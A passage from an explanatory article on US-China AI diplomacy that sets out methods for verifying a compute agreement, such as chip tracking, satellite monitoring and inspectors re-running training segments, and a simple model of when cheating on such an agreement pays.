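Falcucci concedes that the study was about the public rather than political leaders, and that Amodei may be right about China. Events in September suggest that harsh words matter less than Falcucci fears, at least for small steps. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering on 14 September, and the two governments agreed on the incident channel less than two weeks later. But Amodei runs a company, and the same words from an American president might have done more damage.

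Friendly words have not achieved much either. Trump calls Xi his friend and boasts of their very special relationship, but still opposes strong rules on AI.

### What inspectors could check

Neither country would accept a limit on its own developers without verification, a way to check that the other was keeping its side of the agreement. Most proposals for verification in AI focus on computing power, because chips are easier to track than models.

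| What to check | How | State of the method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Factory records, serial numbers, customs data | Could start fairly soon | Chips that companies already own |
| Where chips are | Spot inspections, timed signals | Early commercial use | Owners who tamper with or disconnect them |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, heat, electricity supply | Established for big sites | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
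| Training runs | Inspectors re-run samples of the work | Research stage | Runs that nobody declares |
| Use of new models inside a company | Resident inspectors, computing records, whistleblowers | Just beginning | Needs exceptional access |

Counting new chips is the simplest check. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves and later check a sample against the owner's declaration. China would also have to let inspectors into its own factories. Existing chips are harder to count because Chinese companies would have to declare smuggled hardware, which they would be unlikely to do without some kind of amnesty.

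Satellites can find the largest data centres. A site with 100,000 chips draws around 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes, and cooling equipment and power lines on that scale are hard to hide. But the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3 would draw only about 3 megawatts and fit inside an ordinary commercial building. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, or to spread training over several sites, satellites will miss more of the important training runs.

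Satellite images also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check that, inspectors could require a developer to keep a record of each training run, including the data, the code and regular copies of the partly trained model. They would then repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the run on chips they trusted. If the resulting model wasn't nearly the same as the recorded copy, the record was probably false.

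Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. Suppose a developer divides its record into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50. Inspectors who check 10 at random have about a 40% chance of finding a false one, and those who check 40 have about an 88% chance. The hard part is protecting trade secrets, since the inspectors would need to handle the developer's code and data without passing them to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. That probably requires a secure facility that both governments trust and hardware that neither could secretly alter.

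This method works only for runs that the developer declares. A country that wanted to cheat would more likely declare its ordinary runs honestly and do the forbidden one somewhere else. Finding that site depends on chip counts, electricity monitoring, intelligence work and insiders willing to report it.

Amodei's speed limit would be even harder to verify, because it would govern work inside the laboratory. Anthropic has agreed to admit outside evaluators, but neither country has come close to letting the other's inspectors into its leading laboratories. A cap on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but it would control how quickly AI improves itself less directly.

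### When cheating does not pay

Verification does not have to catch every violation. It has to catch enough of them that cheating is a bad bet. Suppose that a country which cheats without detection gains G, and one whose cheating comes to light loses L, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is p, a cheater can expect to gain

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which happens when p is at least G ÷ (G + L). With a gain of 4 and a loss of 6, inspectors need a 40% chance of catching a cheater. The required chance changes a great deal with the stakes:

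| Situation | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Heavier penalty | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Larger prize for cheating | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Larger prize, and detection comes too late to punish much | 14 | 1 | 93% |

A heavier penalty can make up for weak inspection, so a threat to cut off chips might be more useful for deterring violations of an agreement than for forcing one. The threat works only if a potential cheater expects the other side to carry it out, and a government that depends on Chinese rare earths might hesitate to do so.

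If a secret project could produce AI systems that do most research by themselves, the gain from cheating on an agreement might be enormous, and a country that succeeded before anyone noticed might have little to fear from punishment. Inspections good enough for an agreement about today's models could then be far too weak. An early agreement might therefore be easier to enforce than a late one, although the methods for checking compliance would be less mature.

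The formula assumes that governments know these numbers and agree on them, but they don't. China might think that American inspectors would catch Chinese cheating but that Chinese inspectors would miss American cheating, and refuse to sign even if the system was adequate for both countries.

How long a violation takes also matters. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering a secret project in any month, they have a 34% chance of catching one that lasts four months and a 41% chance of catching one that lasts five. In the starting example, that extra month is enough to make the expected loss from cheating exceed the expected gain. Faster AI research would shorten the secret project, so inspectors would have to improve every year to keep the same chance of finding it in time.
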